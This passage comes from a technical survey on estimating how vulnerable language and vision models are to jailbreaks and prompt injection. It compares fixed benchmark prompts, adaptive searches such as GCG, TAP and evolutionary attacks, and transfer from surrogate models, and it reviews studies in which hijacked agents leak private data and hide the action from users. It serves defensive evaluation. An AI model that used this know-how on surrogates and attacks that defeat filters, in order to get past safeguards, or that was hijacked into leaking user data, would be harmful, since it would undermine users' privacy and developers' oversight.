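A model's white-box vulnerability depends on the attack's goal, such as making the model misdescribe a picture or answer a harmful request. A lower bound for one goal carries over to another only if every response that achieves the first also achieves the second, as with targeted and untargeted attacks on a classifier. A bound for misdescribing pictures doesn't carry over to answering harmful requests, because a model can call a bird a boat and still refuse every harmful request.

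The 73% result therefore shows that GPT-6 Astra is highly vulnerable to misdescription at 16 levels, but it puts no lower bound on how often an image could make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A failed image jailbreak also would not show that a model describes altered pictures correctly. The test cases differ too, since Zhao and colleagues used pairs of photographs and Schaeffer and colleagues used harmful requests.

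Schaeffer and colleagues could change every pixel as much as they liked, yet their jailbreaks hardly transferred between open models, while misdescription attacks worked on closed models even when limited to 16 levels. Misdescription can also do harm without bypassing a refusal, for instance when an agent relies on a picture to decide what to buy.

To bound a commercial model's vulnerability to image jailbreaks, a tester has to send it harmful requests with the images and check whether it complies. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) claims that images built on an open model can get past Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards.

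## Fixed sets of attack prompts used to test newer models

Developers often test a new language model with existing attack prompts. People found these prompts by attacking older models and saved the ones that worked as a benchmark that anyone can rerun. Running the benchmark on a new model is a transfer attack. The older models are the surrogates, and nobody adjusts the prompts to the target.

The success rate is therefore a lower bound on the new model's vulnerability. As with combined attacks on images, the tester gets the highest bound by counting a task as a success if any saved prompt works. Benchmarks often report the share of prompts that succeed, which can be much lower. If each task has 20 prompts and exactly one works, only 5% of prompts succeed, but an attacker who can test them all on a private copy of the model succeeds on every task.

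### Why success rates fall over time

A benchmark's attack success rate tends to fall with each generation of models. Newer models may be harder to attack, but the rate can also fall because developers train them on attacks that worked on older ones, or because published prompts enter the training data by accident. Developers also train filters on known attacks. Several of the filters that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* were small classifiers trained on such attacks and ordinary text.

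Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, point out that existing benchmarks still contain attacks on old models that are becoming irrelevant. If a developer trains a model to ignore all 1,000 prompts in a benchmark and changes nothing else, the attack success rate falls to zero, but a reworded prompt may still work.

Chance also lowers the success rate, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful prompts on the models where people had found them, and many failed the second time. On Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A set of prompts that all succeeded once can therefore lose up to half its success rate when rerun on the same model.

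### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues used 12 published defences for language models to study how researchers evaluate such defences. Three add instructions or markers to the prompt, three retrain the model on attacks, four use a separate filter, and two use a secret signal to detect tampering. The original tests mostly used fixed prompts or general-purpose searches with little computing power, and most of the reported attack success rates were near zero.

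The researchers instead searched for attacks on each defended system. Each search proposes prompts, scores the system's responses, keeps the most promising prompts and uses them to produce new ones. They ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradient search:** they used GCG, the token-swapping method, against one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model wrote attacks, and training strengthened whatever had earned it high scores.
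- **Evolutionary search:** a language model rewrote the best earlier prompts, with up to 800 queries to the target for each task.
- **Human attackers:** more than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Two of the prompting defences are Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that Hofer and colleagues also used, succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Success rates were above 90% for most of the 12 defences.

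Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures can't be used to compare the defences. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and the benchmarks and measures of success differed. Even if the tests had been identical, the figures would be lower bounds on vulnerability, so they couldn't be used to rank the defences.

The results also depend heavily on the underlying model. The table gives success rates on AgentDojo for one fixed attack template and for the evolutionary search. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to resist prompt injection.

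| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Meta-SecAlign-70B, fixed | Meta-SecAlign-70B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 5% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 1% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 4% | 99% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 4% | 95% |
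| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 0% | 64% |

The jump from 1% to above 95% for Spotlighting occurs on Meta-SecAlign-70B, where the fixed template succeeded only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template still worked 28% of the time. On GPT-5 Mini, the search reached only 47%, although Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget would raise that rate.

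The problem with fixed prompts is clearest for GPT-5 Mini without any added defence, where the template never worked but the search succeeded on 75% of tasks. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B into Meta-SecAlign-70B reduced the template's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search's only from 100% to 96%. A tester who used only the template would have greatly overestimated the benefit of the fine-tuning.

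In the search figures, a task counts as a success if any prompt worked within 800 queries, so these are not single-try rates. But on Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, the median number of queries before the first success was 13, so long runs of lucky guesses don't explain most of the successes.

PIGuard resisted attacks best in the table, but it also blocked useful work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues question whether it would still resist attacks if its operator tuned it to raise fewer false alarms.

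### People against automated search

The competition included 40 challenges, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. People and the evolutionary search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69%, so adaptive search can miss attacks that people find. However, this compares hundreds of people with one run of the search. Of the three participants who tried all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

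The share of human submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, but Spotlighting may not have made the model weaker. Participants could win money by shortening a prompt that already worked, so many submissions may have been variations on one success.

### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes both fixed and adaptive tests that Google DeepMind ran on Gemini. In each test, Gemini has access to a user's private information and reads an email or calendar entry containing an attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the information to the attacker.

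The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks against an earlier version, paired with safe responses. They then tested it with 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised on Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They also ran three kinds of search directly on each model to find a single instruction that would work across many conversations. The table gives the success rates for stealing a passport number.

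| Search run on the tested model | Gemini 2.0, email | Gemini 2.5, email | Gemini 2.0, calendar | Gemini 2.5, calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Actor-Critic, like TAP, uses a language model to write and revise instructions, while Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that help. The fine-tuning data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain why TAP lost much more of its success on email than on calendar.

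Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. The 18% comes from a fixed set covering five tools and three kinds of private information, while the 94.6% comes from the best TAP instruction in one calendar scenario, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But that instruction worked across nearly all the test conversations, so Gemini 2.5 was highly vulnerable in that scenario.

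Attacks run directly on the target also missed weaknesses. Beam Search found no successful attacks in the same calendar scenario where TAP reached a 94.6% success rate. Shi and colleagues tested three attacks against each of eight defences for Gemini 2.0. Attacks adapted to the defence did at least as well as prompts reused from the undefended model in 16 of the 24 cases, but the reused prompts did better in the other eight. The researchers suspect that the defences in those eight cases misled the search without removing the weakness, much as gradient masking does in image classifiers.

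The tests covered only the model, without the other safeguards Google adds in its products, so the results put no lower bound on the vulnerability of the complete system.

### How often competition prompts work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues provide unusually detailed data on transfer between current models. In their competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. To count as a success, an attempt usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. People succeeded 8,648 times, and success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

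The researchers then chose 2,679 successful prompts, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and tried them on all 13 models and two others. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. These rates include prompts that people had found on the target itself. People had found 44 of the prompts on Opus 4.5, and at least half of those worked on it again. Without those 44, its transfer rate is at most about 1.7%.

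How often a prompt worked on other models depended strongly on which model people had found it on. The 44 prompts found on Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Prompts found on Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. A strong model would therefore look safer on a benchmark made mostly of prompts found on weak models than on a benchmark made of prompts found on other strong models.

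Dziemian and colleagues suggest that prompts which defeat a well-defended model exploit deeper weaknesses that many models share. Another explanation is that these prompts came from easier scenarios. In the main rounds, people defeated Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and other models may have been especially vulnerable in those too. Comparing prompts within the same scenario would help tell these two explanations apart. Participants could adapt a prompt that had worked on one model before trying it on another, which may have raised the transfer rates.

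Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition, so the researchers could use it to test the prompts on a newer model. The prompts succeeded on it 16% of the time, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the prompts were developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave the newer model an advantage in this comparison, but there were at most 369 of these. Even if all 369 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro, removing them would leave rates of about 36% and 19%. The newer model resisted these prompts better, but people had not yet had a chance to search for prompts that worked on it.

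Only a small part of the collection is publicly downloadable. That part includes 95 prompts that worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model tested. If these 95 also fail on another closed model, that is very weak evidence that the model is safe, because they include none of the Qwen prompts known to transfer to closed models.

### System cards from Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers publish system cards describing the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's cards list results from an external benchmark separately from results against "adaptive attackers", and the two support different conclusions.

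Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a prompt-injection benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. TechFeed says Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and two government institutes. It replaced an older one on which Claude models were already close to the best possible score. According to results quoted in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time on Opus 5, 5.5% on Opus 4.8 and 20.0% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

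The prompts in this fixed set were probably developed against models in Gray Swan's competitions. The results show that Opus 5 resists these particular attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, but not that it would resist new attacks ten times as well. Gray Swan gives participating developers the successful attacks on their own models. A developer that trained on those prompts could improve its score without fixing the underlying weakness, though it is unclear whether Anthropic trained on them.

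Adaptive tests of the same model can give very different results depending on its environment and the number of attempts, so a single figure would hide both effects. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

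Published accounts don't always make clear whether a success rate came from fixed prompts or adaptive attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100 to a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat attributes the same figures to adaptive campaigns in coding environments. If the prompts were fixed, the 63% could greatly understate how often an attacker who adapted them would succeed.

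If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured rate was lower, which suggests that the model consistently resisted these attacks in some situations and was much more vulnerable in others.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios. Even with no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on this attack's success rate is about 2.3%, assuming the scenarios are a random sample of the ones that matter. That limit doesn't apply to other attacks.

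VentureBeat's comparison gives less detail about OpenAI's methods. It contrasts Anthropic's 200-attempt adaptive campaigns with OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which also reports resistance to attempted jailbreaks. OpenAI's result is a transfer rate if it used jailbreaks written for earlier models, but comes from a direct test if it searched for jailbreaks on GPT-5 itself. The strength of a direct test depends on the search method and the number of attempts.

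### What fixed sets are good for

Fixed sets take much less time to run than new searches. Hofer and colleagues needed about 0.6 hours for each TAP search on one combination of tasks. Four searches on each of their 80 combinations would take about 190 hours, and a tester would have to repeat them for every new model. A saved prompt needs only one response, or a few to allow for chance. But adaptive attacks aren't always expensive. Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful instruction against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to find.

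Fixed sets can also be rerun unchanged, so they help catch regressions, where an update brings back an old weakness or creates a new one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 saved prompts work on the old version of a model and 40 work on the new version. Fewer prompts work overall, but if only 30 work on both versions, ten that used to fail now succeed. The developer can rerun those ten to rule out chance and then look for what changed. An adaptive search might produce different prompts for each version and miss the regression.

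A developer can keep an old set to check for regressions and add new prompts to look for current weaknesses. Gray Swan now repeats its competition regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. New prompts make scores from different rounds hard to compare, so a tester should run the older model on the new set too. Even then, the comparison favours the newer model if people found some of the new prompts by attacking the older one.

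## What made a surrogate informative across the cases

A surrogate is informative about a target if attacks built on it succeed nearly as often as the best direct attack does, or at least if the two success rates rise and fall together. The table compares the two rates in the main cases. Each figure is the share of inputs or attempts on which the attack succeeded or the target made an error.

| Target | Surrogate | What they shared | Transfer | Best direct | Comparable? |
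|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary copy | Architecture | 1.5% | 42.7% | Yes |
| Robust CIFAR-10 network | Separately trained robust copy | Architecture, defence | 26.5% | 42.7% | Yes |
| Guided denoiser and classifier | Bare classifier | Classifier | 25% | 100% | Yes |
| Mean filter and ResNet-50 | DDIM and ResNet-50 | Classifier, kind of defence | 94.2% | 100% | Yes |
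| One-step-trained Inception v3 | Ordinary networks | Task | 40.8% | 64.8% | Yes |
| PubDef (CIFAR-10) | 24 public models | Task | 11.4% | 100% | Roughly: the dataset for the direct rate is not named |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Architecture | 0.4% | 32.2% | Yes |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Robust ViT-B | Kind of defence | 7.4% | 32.2% | Yes |
| LLaVA with SimCLIP | LLaVA with FARE | Everything except the encoder's fine-tuning | 11.6% | 12.8% | Yes |
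| Claude 2 | Vicuna and Guanaco | Unknown | 2.1% | 100% | No: different requests and a freer direct attack |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | Unknown | under 1% | 4.7% | Partly: same tasks, different attack methods |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | Earlier Llama 3 model | Model line, earlier version of the defence | 63.9% | 78.3% | Partly: the direct attack started from the transferred suffix |
| Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.0 | Developer, model family | 18% | 94.6% | No: many scenarios against one |
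| GPT-5 Mini | None (one saved template) | Unknown | 0% | 75% | Partly: the direct attack had up to 800 tries |

The figures for the guided denoiser, the one-step-trained network and PubDef include errors these systems make even when not attacked. Such errors probably account for almost all of the denoiser's 25%.

With ordinary errors subtracted, the transfer rate in the rows marked "yes" ranges from about 1% to 94% of the direct rate. The three highest ratios (94%, 91% and 62%) come from surrogates with the same kind of defence as the target. But those surrogates also shared an architecture or a classifier with the target, so the table alone can't show which shared feature mattered.

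### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer by comparing the gradients of the two models. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ the surrogate's. Their argument assumes a small step δ of straight-line length ε:

1. The target's loss rises by about δ · g.
2. The attacker, who sees only the surrogate, takes the step that raises the surrogate's loss most, δ = ε · ĝ/‖ĝ‖.
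3. Substituting this step gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos(ĝ, g)

A direct attack uses g itself, so its cosine is 1 and the loss rises by ε‖g‖.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, the target's gradient is (3, 4) and ε = 1. The direct attack takes the step (0.6, 0.8), which raises the loss by 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0. A surrogate with gradient (4, 3) gives the step (0.8, 0.6), which raises the target's loss by 4.8. If the target gets the image wrong only after a rise of 4.9, the direct attack succeeds and the transfer attack fails, even though the cosine between the two gradients is 0.96. With a surrogate gradient of (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the target's loss doesn't rise.

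Success rates can therefore differ much more than the losses. If every image needed a rise of 4.9, the direct attack would always succeed and the transfer attack from (4, 3) never would, whereas both would always succeed if the required rise were 3. A larger budget can also make up for poor alignment. With a cosine of c, the transfer attack needs 1/c times the direct attack's budget, which is 4% more for a cosine of 0.96 and ten times as much for a cosine of 0.1.

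The cosine applies when the budget limits straight-line distance. When the budget instead limits the change to each pixel, the best step depends only on the sign of each part of the gradient. The target's gradient (3, 4) and the surrogate's gradient (4, 3) lead to the same step, (1, 1), so both attacks raise the target's loss by 7. The surrogate with gradient (4, −3) leads to the step (1, −1), which lowers the target's loss by 1.

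Normalised transfer success is meant to separate two causes of low transfer. In the formula, a target that resists small changes in any direction has a small ‖g‖, and a surrogate that is a poor guide to the target gives a small cosine.

### Surrogate complexity and the limits of the formula

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s and on Android malware detectors. They trained surrogates and targets on separate examples. For each type of model, they made a simple version and a complex one, mostly by changing the strength of regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients had a higher ratio of transfer error to direct error.

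Simple surrogates worked better on average, even with only a fifth of the training data. A complex model's loss has many small peaks, and their positions change when the model learns from a different sample of examples. If an attack climbs one of these peaks, the target may have no similar peak there. Attacks transferred less well from surrogates whose loss varied more across ten training sets.

Simple models were also harder to attack directly, because their gradients were smaller. But gradient size is a fair measure of vulnerability only within one type of model. In the digit test, a weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

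The linear approximation fails for some models and attacks. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has no useful gradient, yet attacks from most other digit classifiers fooled it with small changes. One tree had a rule that split the digits by whether a single pixel value exceeded 0.002, so the attack only had to raise that value from 0 to 0.028. Random forests were much more robust in the malware test, where the attacker could add at most 30 features to an app and often missed the ones that mattered.

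Transfer sometimes beats a direct attack, which the formula implies is impossible. This happened in some tests of data poisoning, where the attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother surrogate can lead the attacker to a better maximum of the target's loss than the target's own gradients do. Transfer also beat a direct attack on the one-step-trained Inception v3. Liu and colleagues found strong untargeted transfer between large networks whose gradients were almost at right angles, where the formula predicts little transfer.

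### Similar representations in language models

A tester needs the target's gradient to measure alignment. For text, the measure is also awkward, because an attacker can't take a small step. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, instead compared how language models represent ordinary prompts. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each pair of models, they measured similarity in three steps:

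1. Run 10,000 harmless instructions through both models and record the activations for the last token, about 80% of the way through the layers.
2. In each model, find the 100 other instructions whose activations are closest to those of each instruction.
3. Count the neighbour links that appear in both models and divide by the number that appear in at least one.

If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every instruction, their similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. Few pairs scored above 0.5. Using harmless instructions keeps refusal behaviour from affecting the measure.

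Each model then gave ten responses to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 methods to 313 harmful requests. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A prompt's strength on the source model was its average score there. It succeeded on the target if at least one of the ten responses scored 0.5 or more.

The AUROC measured how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. It is the chance that a prompt which succeeded on the target had a higher strength on the source than one which failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions were better for more similar models, although some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC. No very similar pair had a low AUROC.

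Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks exploit how a model represents a prompt, so models with very similar representations have the same weaknesses. Dissimilar models can still fail on the same prompts if some jailbreak methods work on almost every model and some requests are easy for all of them to refuse. These shared differences in difficulty raise the AUROC regardless of how similar the models are.

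The 380 ordered pairs provide less evidence than 380 independent pairs would. The researchers averaged the AUROC over both directions, which leaves 190 separate values, and each model appears in 19 of them. They found a tighter relationship among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large, so this finding is based on 15 pairs.

AUROC can be high even when the transfer rate is low. If a target fails on only 1% of prompts and those were the strongest on the source, the AUROC is close to 1. Similarity between source and target therefore helps a tester predict which prompts will work on the target, but not how many.

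### Making a surrogate more similar

Angell and colleagues also changed similarity by training. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher from another family, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the student's ability to refuse, they added 5,120 of its own refusals to the training data. They tested three pairs of models. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the pair with the largest gain, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two.

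Jailbreaks that were strong on the trained student worked better on the teacher, in all three pairs and at every strength threshold tested. GCG suffixes built on the trained students also transferred better than those built on the original students. An attacker could therefore improve a surrogate without sending the target a harmful request.

The experiment is good evidence that imitation training can help, but weaker evidence that similarity is the reason. Training also changed which prompts counted as strong on the student. If the student became harder to jailbreak, only the most powerful prompts would have passed the threshold, and those would probably work better on any target. The measured similarity also levelled off early in training, but the transfer results did not follow the same pattern. Training a student on an unrelated teacher would help separate these explanations. Imitation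 isn't always enough, since Meade and colleagues' copy of Llama 2 remained a useless surrogate for the original.

### A matching defence

Including the target's kind of defence in the surrogate made the biggest difference in the purifier tests and against Meta-SecAlign-8B. The attacker then follows a gradient that accounts for what the defence will do to the input.

However, an undefended surrogate can work better against a defence that masks gradients, such as one-step training. A tester who suspects masking should therefore use both kinds of surrogate.

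The surrogate also has to match the target fairly closely. Wang and colleagues, who ran the purifier tests, didn't test transfer between different kinds of defence, such as from an adversarially trained network to a purifier. They warn that switching at random between defences of the same kind may give little protection, because a single image can work against all of them.

### Shared origins and shared data

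Two models can come from the same pretraining run, or from separate runs on the same data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested which matters more. They took 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, and tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on the resulting 150 models.

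| What two models shared | Correlation of success rates across prompts | Prompts reliable on one that were also reliable on the other | Success of one model's best prompts on the other, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| The same data, separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A prompt counts as reliable here if it worked at least 90% of the time. Sharing the data added little unless the models also came from the same run. Chang and colleagues repeated one run on their own hardware with the same random seed, and the resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with those from the original run and from a second repeat.

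The models in the last row still had the same architecture, size and safety training, so 0.779 doesn't measure agreement between unrelated models. Part of the agreement also comes from some prompts being stronger against every model. When Chang and colleagues removed the average effects of each jailbreak template and each request, the advantage of sharing a run grew from 0.210 to 0.525 on the prompts that allowed this test. This supports the explanation for why attacks can transfer well between dissimilar models.

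The last column suggests that overall success rates carry over better than the ranking of attacks. A model's best prompts worked almost as often on a model from a separate run, but the best of 91 templates stayed the best in only 27% of pairs from separate runs, compared with 67% of pairs from the same run. All these figures come from small models and fixed prompts, and optimised suffixes may depend more on the particular model.

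*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied models fine-tuned from a public parent. Suffixes optimised on the parent with GCG succeeded on 9.4% to 39.6% of requests to its fine-tuned versions. In six of eight cases, they succeeded more often than suffixes optimised on a group of surrogates chosen without knowing the parent.

This seems to conflict with two other results. *Snare* reports that suffixes stopped working after LoRA fine-tuning, and images built on ordinary CLIP failed against its robust descendants. The purpose of the fine-tuning may explain the CLIP result, since a shared origin helps only if later training leaves the weakness in place. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, mathematics and code, whereas the robust encoders were trained to resist the kind of attack under test.

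### Robustness and architecture

In the image tests, choosing a surrogate about as robust as the target mattered more than choosing one with the same architecture. But even when robustness matched, transfer attacks often missed most of what a direct attack found.

Architecture can make a large difference between models with the same training. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a test with five ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their training settings. When an attack made one network misclassify a set of images, the other four also misclassified 82% to 91% of them.

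Far fewer of these images fooled vision transformers. The count includes images that the other networks might have got wrong anyway, and nobody can calculate a ratio without direct attacks on those networks.

A shared component can help in the same way. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tests models that compare two satellite pictures to map what has changed. Direct attacks succeeded 88.11% of the time on average, and transfer attacks only 4.43%. The direct rates were all between 85% and 90%, so the low transfer rate can't be due to robust targets. The highest transfer rate, 26.59%, was from one model to another with the same image encoder, although attacks in the reverse direction succeeded only 12.76% of the time.

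### Attack strength and the number of surrogates

An attack that only just fools the surrogate leaves no margin for differences between the surrogate and the target, so Demontis and colleagues used the whole budget to make the surrogate as confidently wrong as possible. But more optimisation helps only if it exploits weaknesses that the target shares. The ten-step attack transferred worse than the one-step attack to several ordinary networks, and Zou and colleagues' suffixes began to transfer less well halfway through the search.

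Attacks designed for transfer can sometimes make up for a surrogate that lacks the target's defence. Wang and colleagues' benchmark of transfer methods used an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The basic ten-step attack made a system with the guided denoiser fail on 5.9% of images, while GRA made it fail on 73.6%. Against an adversarially trained network, switching to GRA raised the error rate only from 39.7% to 49.7%. At least for these two targets, GRA was therefore much better at getting past a filter than at overcoming a difference in robustness between surrogate and target.

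*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested combinations of methods with ten surrogates and ten targets. The best combination reduced the targets' average accuracy to 42.42% on images that all of them had classified correctly. Adding either of two image transformations made the attack slightly weaker, so a tester can't assume that a more elaborate attack transfers better.

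A simple model shows what several surrogates can add. Suppose every model's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part that all the models share and a part of its own, at right angles to everyone else's. Let s be the squared length of the shared part. The average gradient of n surrogates then has a cosine with the target's gradient of

s / √( s + (1 − s)/n )

With s = 0.1, the cosine is 0.10 for one surrogate, 0.18 for four and 0.22 for eight. Averaging cancels what is specific to each surrogate, but the cosine can't exceed √0.1, or about 0.32, however many surrogates are used. If the target shares nothing with the group, adding surrogates doesn't help.

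That fits the results for PubDef and for image jailbreaks, where eight models closely related to the target were far better surrogates than eight varied ones.

### Calibrating on open siblings

None of these conditions tells a tester how far a transfer rate falls below the direct rate on a closed model. Gradient alignment and representational similarity both require access to the target's internals. A tester can instead measure the gap on open siblings, meaning open models that resemble the target as closely as possible in origin, training and defences:

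1. Build an attack on a surrogate and measure its transfer rate on each sibling.
2. Run the strongest available direct attack on each sibling, with the same inputs, budget, number of tries and scoring.
3. Divide the transfer rate by the direct rate to get a ratio for each sibling.
4. Measure the transfer rate on the closed target and divide it by the siblings' ratios.

The result is an estimate of the direct attack's success rate on the target, but only the measured transfer rate is a lower bound on that success rate.

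Tan and colleagues' results show how precise such an estimate might be. They fine-tuned each of eight public models on five tasks and ran GCG on both the fine-tuned versions and the parent. The table gives averages over each model's five versions.

| Parent | GCG directly on the fine-tuned versions | GCG transferred from the parent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 0.51 |
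| Llama-2-13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 0.39 |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 0.51 |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 0.38 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 0.56 |

The transfer figures count only suffixes that also worked on the parent, so they may be slightly low. If a closed model had a transfer rate of 20% from its parent, these ratios would imply a direct rate of about 36% to 63%.

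A tester should check the method on the siblings before using it on the target, by predicting each sibling's direct rate from the others. The Llama-2-7B ratio predicts a direct rate of 18% for the Llama-2-13B versions, but the measured rate was 29.6%. The Qwen-7B ratio predicts 82% for the Qwen2.5-7B versions, but the measured rate was 59.0%. Estimates from even related models can therefore be wrong by more than a third.

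The ratio also depends on the attack. With AutoDAN, which searches for readable jailbreak prompts, the ratios in the same test ranged from 0.39 to 0.79. Tan and colleagues' own attack, PGP, uses the parent's activations and other models fine-tuned from the same parent to find prompts that transfer. It succeeded more often than direct GCG on all eight sets of models, and its success rate on the Llama-2-13B versions was 62.6%. An estimate based on GCG would therefore be well below the white-box vulnerability of the Llama-2-13B versions.

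A tester has some reason to apply the siblings' ratio to the target if the target differs from the siblings only in ways that they differ from one another. A company's private fine-tune of a public model may meet this condition if the siblings are also fine-tunes of that model. A privately pretrained model is harder to match, because Chang and colleagues' results suggest that training a sibling on the same data isn't enough. They also found that one model can be a poor guide to others trained on the same data, so it is safer to use several siblings and report the full range of estimates.

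A defence that only the target has makes the ratio invalid, because the defence can block transferred attacks without stopping an attacker who adapts to it. Nasr and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how large the error can be. Without an added defence, the fixed template succeeded 30% of the time and the adaptive search 100%, a ratio of 0.30. With the PromptGuard filter, the template succeeded 26% of the time. Dividing by 0.30 predicts 87% for the search, close to the measured 94%. With the PIGuard filter, the template never succeeded, so the ratio predicts 0%, but the search succeeded on 71% of tasks.

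If the tester knows what kind of defence the target uses, they can add a similar one to the siblings and measure the ratio again. The new ratio is reliable only to the extent that the added defence resembles the target's. For example, a surrogate with a mean filter was a far worse guide to DiffPure than one with DDIM. If the tester doesn't know what defences the operator has added, they have no basis for choosing a ratio.
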